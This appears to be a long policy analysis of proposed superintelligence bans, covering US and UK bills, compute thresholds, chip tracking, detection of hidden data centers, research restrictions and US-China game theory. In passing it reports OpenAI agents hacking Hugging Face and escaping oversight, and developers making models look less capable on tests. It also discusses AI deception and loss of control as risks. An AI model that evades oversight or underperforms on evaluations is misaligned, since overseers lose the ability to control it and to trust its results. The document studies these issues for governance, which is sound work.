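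The summary also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. This is much closer to what supporters of a ban fear, and it wouldn't cover a system that is merely good at translation. But nobody can test for this capability directly. An evaluator can check whether a model finds security flaws or lies to its supervisors, then estimate whether those skills would be enough for a takeover, but the estimate will always be open to dispute.

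Another problem with any definition based on abilities is that a company may learn it has broken the law only after training the system. A computation limit is easier to obey because engineers know how much computation a training run will use before they start it. Requiring companies to submit plans before development helps somewhat, since officials could refuse an obviously reckless project, but they would have to rely on a forecast of the system's abilities.

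### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The sponsors tried to deal with this by also banning systems that show earlier warning signs. According to Del Schlangen's 19 November article in the magazine Reason, the bill as introduced defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company.

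The listed traits include the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Schlangen mainly objects that this would outlaw AI that frontier companies have already built. The sponsors themselves said in their September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, current frontier models show at least two of the six traits.

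This is a strong objection to the drafting. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Yet an insurer that uses a leading model to read claims may possess a system that can also write AI research code, and a pension fund that buys Anthropic shares might be funding such a system. Even a narrow program for designing proteins could arguably help with a biological weapon, so this list may cover narrow AI too. If possession and funding are illegal and the traits are already common, the distinction between frontier development and ordinary investment largely disappears.

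Sanders and Casar could reply that current frontier models really are dangerous and that the law should cover them. That position is consistent, but they would have to justify withdrawing products that millions of people use, and Casar's reassurances suggest he doesn't intend to do that. Congress could instead exempt models released before a certain date, as MIRI's draft in effect does. It could also define each trait by a score on a specified test, so that a model that tells a white lie in a role-playing game wouldn't count as one that deceives humans.

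Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. Penalizing only intentional violations would be nearly useless, because hardly any developer sets out to build a model that deceives people. But a recklessness standard is a problem when the prohibited traits are vague, because an engineer can't judge whether she is taking a serious risk of breaking the law if she doesn't know what it prohibits.

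Since the election Casar has concentrated on recursive self-improvement. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* in November that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. But according to Schlangen, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

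A definition would be hard to write because programmers at AI companies use models to fix bugs, analyze experiments and draft papers, each of which speeds up research a little. A law could prohibit systems that run the whole research cycle without people, but a company could keep a few employees involved and still get most of the speedup. The law could instead limit the computation that AI agents use for AI research, which would be easier to measure if inspectors could distinguish that work from other programming.

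### Marcus's objection and Aguirre's wording

Gary Marcus opposed the proposal within hours of its announcement on 3 September. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) was responding to that announcement, with its "match or exceed" definition, and not to the text that Sanders introduced almost three weeks later. He considers a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad, especially if the United States acts alone.

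He also calls the proposal naive about the difficulty of measuring AI against human performance, and warns that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". He gives no examples, but an official could choose tests that a favored company's model fails and a critic's model passes, then shut down the critic. Companies would have an incentive to make their models look less capable than they are. These worries apply equally to the later wording, since "exceeds" requires the same kind of comparison.

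His complaint about research is less convincing. According to the summary, the bill would prohibit developing and deploying superintelligence, and it isn't obvious that studying how such a system might work would count as doing either. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, although the domestic ban would take effect without them.

Marcus prefers wording from Aguirre that would let work continue on narrow tools and on systems "significantly below the current frontier" in programming, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build anything more capable only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align and control it. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet, and so a reason to do the safety research, whereas only Congress could lift a permanent ban.

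This is better drafting than a list of traits because it compares a new model with existing ones instead of with people, which is much easier to test. It also wouldn't affect most businesses that adapt older models. But "current" needs a date. If it means the best system at the time, every approved model raises the limit for everyone without approval. If it means the frontier on the day the law passes, officials will need to preserve that day's leading models and good records of their performance so that they can still make the comparison ten years later.

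### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, it would also monitor and restrict the precursors to superintelligence, and start the process for Britain to lead negotiations on an international agreement.

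More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but it was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning the government did not propose it. These bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November (Stan, 2026).

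Sobel has also argued for a separate amendment that would give the government an AI "kill switch". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition doesn't mention human intelligence, so it would allow a brilliant but harmless mathematics program and might prohibit a moderately intelligent system that was very good at hacking.

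A system would have to be capable of all three, because the definition joins them with "and". The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped oversight for a time, but they hardly upset international stability. The definition therefore looks less likely than the American list of traits to catch ordinary products. But a system could meet all three conditions only when it was already extremely dangerous. That may be acceptable for an emergency power to shut something down, but a ban meant to prevent such systems would have to apply earlier, which is presumably why the main bill also covers precursors.

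### How better methods move the line

Computation limits avoid most of these arguments about definitions, but they weaken with time. If methods keep improving threefold a year, then after four years a run at MIRI's limit would be worth:

10²⁴ × 3⁴ = 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at today's efficiency

That is about four times GPT-4's estimated total. The effect is noticeable over shorter periods too. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On this trend, a developer could match it in January 2027 with a little over 4 × 10²³ FLOP, comfortably within the limit. A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit within the limit in a little over six years.

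The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over four years, the slow end of that range gives an 11-fold gain and the fast end about 780-fold. A run at the limit might then perform as well as one that used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP without those gains. Fast progress may therefore make a treaty close to useless even if it seems safe under the slow estimate.

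Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of the benefit of post-training. Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate that benefit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques they reviewed improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

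For a model at MIRI's limit, 1% is 10²² FLOP, a tenth of what the draft allows for post-training. The separate cap would therefore block very large post-training runs but allow many of the low-compute techniques Davidson and colleagues had in mind. With a fivefold gain on top of four years of better methods, a legal run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Grok 4's estimated total. Gains on one benchmark often don't carry over to another, so this estimate is rough.

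Developers can also get better results by letting a trained model reason for longer before it answers, as OpenAI began doing with its o-series models in 2024. A limit on training doesn't cover this computation. Scher and colleagues describe the o-series as an early sign that ability may be starting to depend less on training size. They think their agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse if they waited.

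Aguirre would also limit inference to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. This is the theoretical output of 100,000 H100s, so the limit would not affect an insurer or a hospital. It might not affect a frontier company much either, if the company could split a research project among thousands of agents and count each as a separate system. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat agents that work together as one system, and lawyers could argue for years about which agents meet that definition.

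The most recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Schlangen cites the estimate, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This is a measure of ability, not of efficiency, and part of the improvement may come from larger training runs. But if better methods also started arriving at twice the old pace, the yearly factor would be nine instead of three:

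10²⁴ × 9⁴ ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at today's efficiency

That is above every threshold in the table. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could substantially automate its own development, and METR's finding suggests that AI may be close to that point or already past it. If so, people could use existing models to weaken the treaty's limits if it left those models running. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this down.

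Researchers disagree about whether computation thresholds are a good basis for regulation. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defended thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that need closer testing. That works well for licensing, since a harmless model caught by the filter can pass the tests and go on sale. MIRI's draft uses the threshold as the prohibition itself, which is simpler to apply but gives the developer of a harmless large model no way to show that it should be allowed, unless an exemption covers it.

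The most direct remedy for erosion is to keep lowering the limit. To hold capability constant at the threefold annual rate, the council would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, just above the threshold below which training is unmonitored today. Three H100s can do that much computation in four months, so the ban would by then apply to university departments and small companies whose work nobody now considers frontier AI.

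## Whether violations could be detected

Opponents of a ban often say that nobody could enforce it. An AI chip fits in a suitcase, people can copy a finished model in hours, and a government could build superintelligence in secret while its rivals complied. The ban would then stop only developers willing to obey it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine this objection by splitting enforcement into three tasks:

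1. tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored data center
2. checking that the chips in monitored data centers do only permitted work
3. finding existing chips that nobody has declared

They think governments could manage the first two, although some of the tools still need development. They expect the third to fail before the others, because as methods improve, ever smaller secret sites will be enough to break the rules.

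### Tracking new chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of them, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and it also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

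Inspectors could count chips at a handful of factories, then follow each chip through testing, packaging and delivery to a registered data center. If they couldn't track a factory's output, governments could stop production there and withhold new machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years, because such a plant is too large and complicated.

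A tracking scheme would also have to cover China's own chip industry. Feith (2026), testifying to the US Senate's banking committee, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States this year. American production is equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, each more than twice as powerful as an H100. Even 1% of that would equal about 69,000 B300s, plenty for a large training run.

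American export controls on China are the nearest thing to a test of chip tracking, and the results are not encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of it.

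But export controls mostly screen buyers before a sale, whereas a treaty could require owners to show where their chips are for as long as the chips exist. Counting chips can reveal discrepancies. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference doesn't prove where the rest went, but under such a treaty the company would have to account for them. Comparing customs records can also reveal discrepancies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

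*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts checks on exported chips by whether they verify where the chips are, who is using them, or what they are used for. Some location checks could work remotely. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply, so inspectors would still have to visit.

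Tracking chips would probably cost ordinary customers little. The Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that tracking would raise prices by a few percent, while the cost of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year. At that rate, falling costs would offset a 5% increase in about seven weeks.

### Checking what known chips are doing

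A registry can show where a chip is, but not whether it is processing insurance claims or training a successor to Claude. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips inside these facilities.

An inspector can learn a lot about what chips are doing without reading anyone's data. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange adjustments to its parameters, whereas chips serving customers can work in small, separate groups with much less traffic between groups. Power meters and devices on the network cables can detect these differences.

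The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* goes further. Network devices record what passes between the chips, and the operator commits to its records so that it can't alter them afterwards. Inspectors then pick random samples and run that work again on isolated computers to see whether the results match. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* samples:

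chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

An operator that falsified 1% of its records would have a 95% chance of being caught after 300 checks. Inspectors would therefore need to repeat only a tiny share of the work, if the recording devices capture everything and false records fail the test.

That second condition has become harder to meet because a model's attempts at problems during post-training are themselves inference, and they can use most of the computation. Inspectors would have to find out both whether the chips were producing answers and what the operator did with them.

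Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one of these could verify compliance on its own, so a government could combine several in case one fails. They expect that a determined state could get around the first three until much more research is done. The last three could start almost immediately.

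Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that supporters of Plan A shouldn't call such a system "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and trust that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. He is right that the word doesn't fit. Some of these problems shrink if both governments vet the same devices and keep gathering their own intelligence, but the initial declaration is hard to check because that requires finding chips a government has left off the list.

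If inspectors know where chips are but can't tell what they are being used for, Koopmanschap and Barten would have them cut the building's power and make sure it stays off. That would stop a frontier developer, but a hospital renting chips in the same building would lose its service too. Companies that sell ordinary AI therefore have more reason than anyone to want the monitoring devices to work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends building one fully verifiable data center to learn how to make such monitoring work.

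### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

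They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A cluster that size would rival xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts at 1.4 million H100-equivalents and calls the most powerful AI data center of 2026. It would draw about a gigawatt, enough to power a city like San Diego. Nobody is likely to hide a cluster that large in one place, and one a tenth the size is a more realistic worry.

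*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes Daniel Kokotajlo's view that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centers that governments could declare. One percent of 20.2 million chips is still about 200,000 chips. Scher and colleagues criticize plans that track only new chips because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, even if they are a small share of the total.

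Data centers are usually recognizable by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, but its computers would fit in a 2,000-square-meter building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a large cooling plant beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 chips, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioners.

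Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Unlike most offices, a data center uses power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. The load from 100 chips would not stand out among those of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

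The 10,000 figure rests on one piece of open research, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which is very weak evidence that detection fails below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They say their estimates for concealed sites are especially uncertain.

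Satellite images have already helped check companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, compared images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, with permits and company announcements, and found that the documents alone were not reliable. Epoch AI's open catalogue, which also uses permits and satellite images, now covers 99 data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. But the owners of these data centers weren't trying to hide them, so this work doesn't show that satellites would find concealed ones.

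### Hiding a data center from the people who run it

Most potential violators would find it hard to hide. A company like OpenAI has thousands of employees, well-known offices and rented data centers. A rogue academic might go unnoticed but would struggle to get enough chips. The serious concern is a secret government project, because a government can close its airspace, control its electricity company and threaten anyone who talks.

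Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied a hidden seabed site equivalent to 100,000 H100s. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many faults in such clusters need a technician to clean or reseat a part by hand. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised building on land more likely, though they don't rule out the seabed.

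Large sites on land also need people to build and maintain them. Construction workers, electricians, network technicians and researchers would all know something, and any of them might disclose it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest tracking financial flows and the few hundred to few thousand experts who can contribute to frontier AI or chip production. An intelligence agency would have reason to investigate if several of a country's best AI engineers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town.

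Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. Suppose satellites, electricity records, financial investigations and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of exposing a secret site in a year, and that these chances are independent. Then:

chance of exposure in one year = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

Over two years, the chance of detection rises to 94%. These probabilities are invented, and the weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the methods are independent. A government that hides a site underground, powers it from its own plant and keeps the staff inside weakens three of the methods at once. If only two still worked, the chance of detection in the first year would fall to 51%.

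Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious building. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country can't refuse, though no member has ever done so.

### What a hidden site could train

Whether a hidden site matters depends on what its owner could do with it. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% use:

training time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

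A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, would take about five years on 16 chips and about three days on 10,000 chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips.

| H100s | Power | Visible signs | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | None | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years |
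| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a small building | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Industrial power supply and cooling | 7 hours | 29 days |

Satellites can't enforce a limit as strict as MIRI's, because a hundred chips in a shipping container could break it within ten months without looking unusual from above. Governments would have to rely on knowing where the chips are. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips works well today because 16 chips would take years to reach the threshold. It would work less well as methods improve. After four years of threefold annual improvement, the same 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ run in about three weeks.

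A strict limit leaves room for mistakes, however. A developer who secretly trained a model at ten times MIRI's threshold would still have a weaker model than those people could use legally. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the owner of a 10,000-chip site would have to hide it from inspectors for most of a year.

Even 100,000 chips would have to run for 290 days to exceed Anthony Aguirre's looser limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors could concentrate on large sites, which are easier to find and far fewer. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Governments would have more warning before a violation, but anyone who broke the looser limit would immediately have a model at or beyond today's frontier, which would leave governments much less time to respond.

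The calculation assumes that the chips are all in one place. Developers are getting better at training across separate sites with slow connections between them, which would let several small groups of chips work as one large group. Searching for large buildings would then miss the violation. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research on such methods.

### Policing research

Limits on computation become less effective as AI methods improve, so MIRI would also restrict some AI research. Research is harder to detect than a data center because it lacks visible infrastructure such as cooling towers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. About half of those methods took no more than eight H100s, a single server, to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of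 that size.

The other half needed more, and many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Some of the most important recent advances show their full benefit only at scale. A secret researcher with one server could therefore keep having ideas but often couldn't tell which were good.

Scher lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research or make it harder. Eight target secret projects, 12 target declared organizations such as OpenAI, and five target the use of monitored chips. The last three would stop dangerous models, methods and data from being created or spreading. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would work best against secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion.

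One of the cleverer suggestions is to review the code for every training run on monitored chips. Someone who discovered a better method on a secret server would want to use it on a large cluster, where an inspector who saw the unfamiliar method would know that somebody had done forbidden research. AI could do most of the reading and pass on only suspicious findings, so a company wouldn't have to show its secrets to a foreign official. The review wouldn't work if the violator also had a large secret cluster.

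Other items on the list would make AI research feel like work on nuclear weapons. They include:

- monitoring software on researchers' work computers
- secure offices where personal devices are forbidden
- official review of papers before publication
- sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project
- lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening

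Many of these have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978, and American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. But far more people study AI than ever designed bombs. Scher's best guess is that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, though the number could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions. He accepts that governments could misuse the powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

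He also doesn't say which research would be illegal, and anyone who wants to spare ordinary AI needs an answer. Suppose an engineer finds a way to run a hospital's existing model with half the computation. Hospitals would benefit, and so might anyone training a new model, because running and training a model use much of the same mathematics. A rule narrow enough to permit her work would let some of the gains reach frontier AI, while a broader rule would stop companies from reducing the cost of products they already sell.

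Restrictions could still help without catching everyone. Most scientists wouldn't risk prison, and investors won't fund work they can't sell. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold improvement in methods that used to take one year would take ten at the 10% level. He calls the guess speculative, and the people who continued might include the most determined.

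AI 2040's *Plan A* takes the opposite approach and would make all AI research public. Governments could then see what every declared company was doing, and scientists could discuss their work freely. The drawback is that people running a secret project could also use the published research, which would make hidden chips more valuable.

### When AI does the research

Most of these controls are designed for research done by people. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that limits on training are no longer enough once a model can automate much of AI development, because people can use the finished model to find better methods. Governments would then have to control the model's use as well.

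They may face this problem by the time they sign a treaty. Scher wrote in 2026 that frontier companies were working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, though people still played an important part. He expects AI systems to take on much more of this work within several years, and thinks they will probably be doing a large share of the research, perhaps all of it, when a treaty takes effect.

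The effect on a treaty depends on which parts of the work AI takes over. If a model can write code and run experiments but seldom has good ideas, a secret project would still need human experts, and monitoring them would still be worthwhile. But a small team could run many more experiments by giving the model the routine work. If the model can also come up with the ideas, the project needs only chips, and inspectors would learn very little from tracking scientists.

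Scher would first try to stop anyone from building such a model. A treaty might limit code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a low score wouldn't prove that the model can't do AI research. A model trained on so little code would presumably also be worse at ordinary programming, which many businesses now pay for.

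AI systems that do research need chips, which gives inspectors some chance of finding them. Suppose, to pick an invented figure, that each person on a secret team kept 30 H100s busy with AI assistants. A team of 300 would need 9,000 chips, close to the size of site that satellites can usually find, but a team of 30 would need only 900. The true number of chips per person will fall as models need less computing power to run.

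Scher points out that using AI systems as researchers makes violations harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. People can copy these systems instantly and run them in places where nobody would think to look for a laboratory. An AI system also can't become a whistleblower in the usual sense, or arouse suspicion by moving to a remote town. But reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer objections than reading a scientist's email.

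Detection is difficult because the system usually writes to a person. Scher suggests that software could scan prompts and answers on every monitored chip for signs that someone is using an existing model for frontier research. AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, so adding this category would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign government that the scan covered everything would be much harder. An insurer or a hospital could keep using its model, but its conversations would be scanned because of other people's research.

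Filters would not apply to a model that someone had already downloaded onto undeclared chips. Governments could require developers to secure their strongest models and stop publishing new ones, although Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. A secret project could then use the best model it had copied before the ban to do AI research from its first day.

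## Whether rival states would join and comply

A ban would fail if a powerful state refused to take part, even if violations could be detected perfectly. Opponents argue that a ban would restrain only the countries cautious enough to adopt one, and that the others, above all China, would take the lead.

The objection is strongest if the United States stops alone, as it would under the Sanders and Casar bill until other countries agreed to join. An agreement between the United States and China would bind the two leading countries but leave the rest free to continue. A global treaty would cover the rest too, but it would need the consent of many more governments.

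### If only the United States stopped

MIRI largely accepts the objection to stopping alone, since it expected a Chinese company to catch up in about six months. Later measurements are mostly consistent with that estimate. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring of 2026.

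In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. But K3 scored 32.2% in a joint US-UK test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

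Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that freely downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, or train on its answers by accident. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3%. Later that month, the ranking company Artificial Analysis added harder tests and more private questions. China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now scores 47 in its ranking, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?") that a Kimi model ranked fourth under the old tests fell well down the list under the new ones.

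Four to nine months is a reasonable range for the lead in publicly available models. The real lead could be longer, since Anthropic is withholding its newest models from general release.

The two countries also dispute how China has stayed so close to the US. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

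The answer affects how much time an American halt would buy. A company that depends on copying can catch up with the leader but will find it harder to go further alone. Suppose American developers would otherwise reach some dangerous capability in *T* months. Chinese developers are *g* months behind, and once they reach today's frontier they advance at a fraction *s* of the American pace:

delay from a US halt = *g* + *T*/*s* − *T*

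With a seven-month gap and a capability 12 months away, the halt delays that capability by seven months if Chinese developers keep up the full American pace, and by 19 months if they manage only half that pace. They might well slow down, because they have far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

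So the delay would probably be longer than six months. But at the end of it a Chinese company would be ahead, the alignment problem might still be unsolved, and the United States, having already halted, could no longer offer to halt in exchange for China doing the same. Congress could avoid this by passing a ban that takes effect only when China adopts a matching one.

If China stopped too, the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expected to gain could be enough to bring in other countries. A newcomer would need chips, and the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could withhold the chips or the means of making them. An agreement between the United States and China, backed by a few supplier countries, could hold back countries that never signed it, at least until better methods made large numbers of chips unnecessary.

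### Two countries, two games

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use game theory to ask whether either leader has reason to stop. They begin with the view of people who want to race, which gives each country these payoffs:

- 4 if it races and its rival stops
- 3 if both stop
- 2 if both race
- 0 if it stops and its rival races

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival stops, racing gets it 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing gets it 2 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred to stop together and get 3.

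Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change three of the payoffs. They cut the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a race makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They raise the payoff when both stop from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Each country now does best by matching its rival's choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to leave and chase a hare.

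The third change is the most generous, since two suspicious governments might get little from cooperation beyond the halt itself. But the game can change without it. Start again from the original payoffs and suppose both governments believe that racing will end in loss of control with probability *p*, whoever is racing. Give that outcome a payoff of −10 for both countries. Then:

race alone = 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*

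both race = 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*

stop alone = −10*p*

If the rival has stopped, racing beats stopping only when 4 − 14*p* is more than 3, so *p* must be below about 7%. The last column below shows how sure a government must be that its rival will stop for stopping to be the better choice.

| Believed chance of losing control | Both stop | Race alone | Both race | Stop alone | Confidence needed |
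|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing always pays better |
| 5% | 3 | 3.3 | 1.4 | −0.5 | Racing always pays better |
| 10% | 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | −1 | 82% |
| 20% | 3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −2 | 47% |

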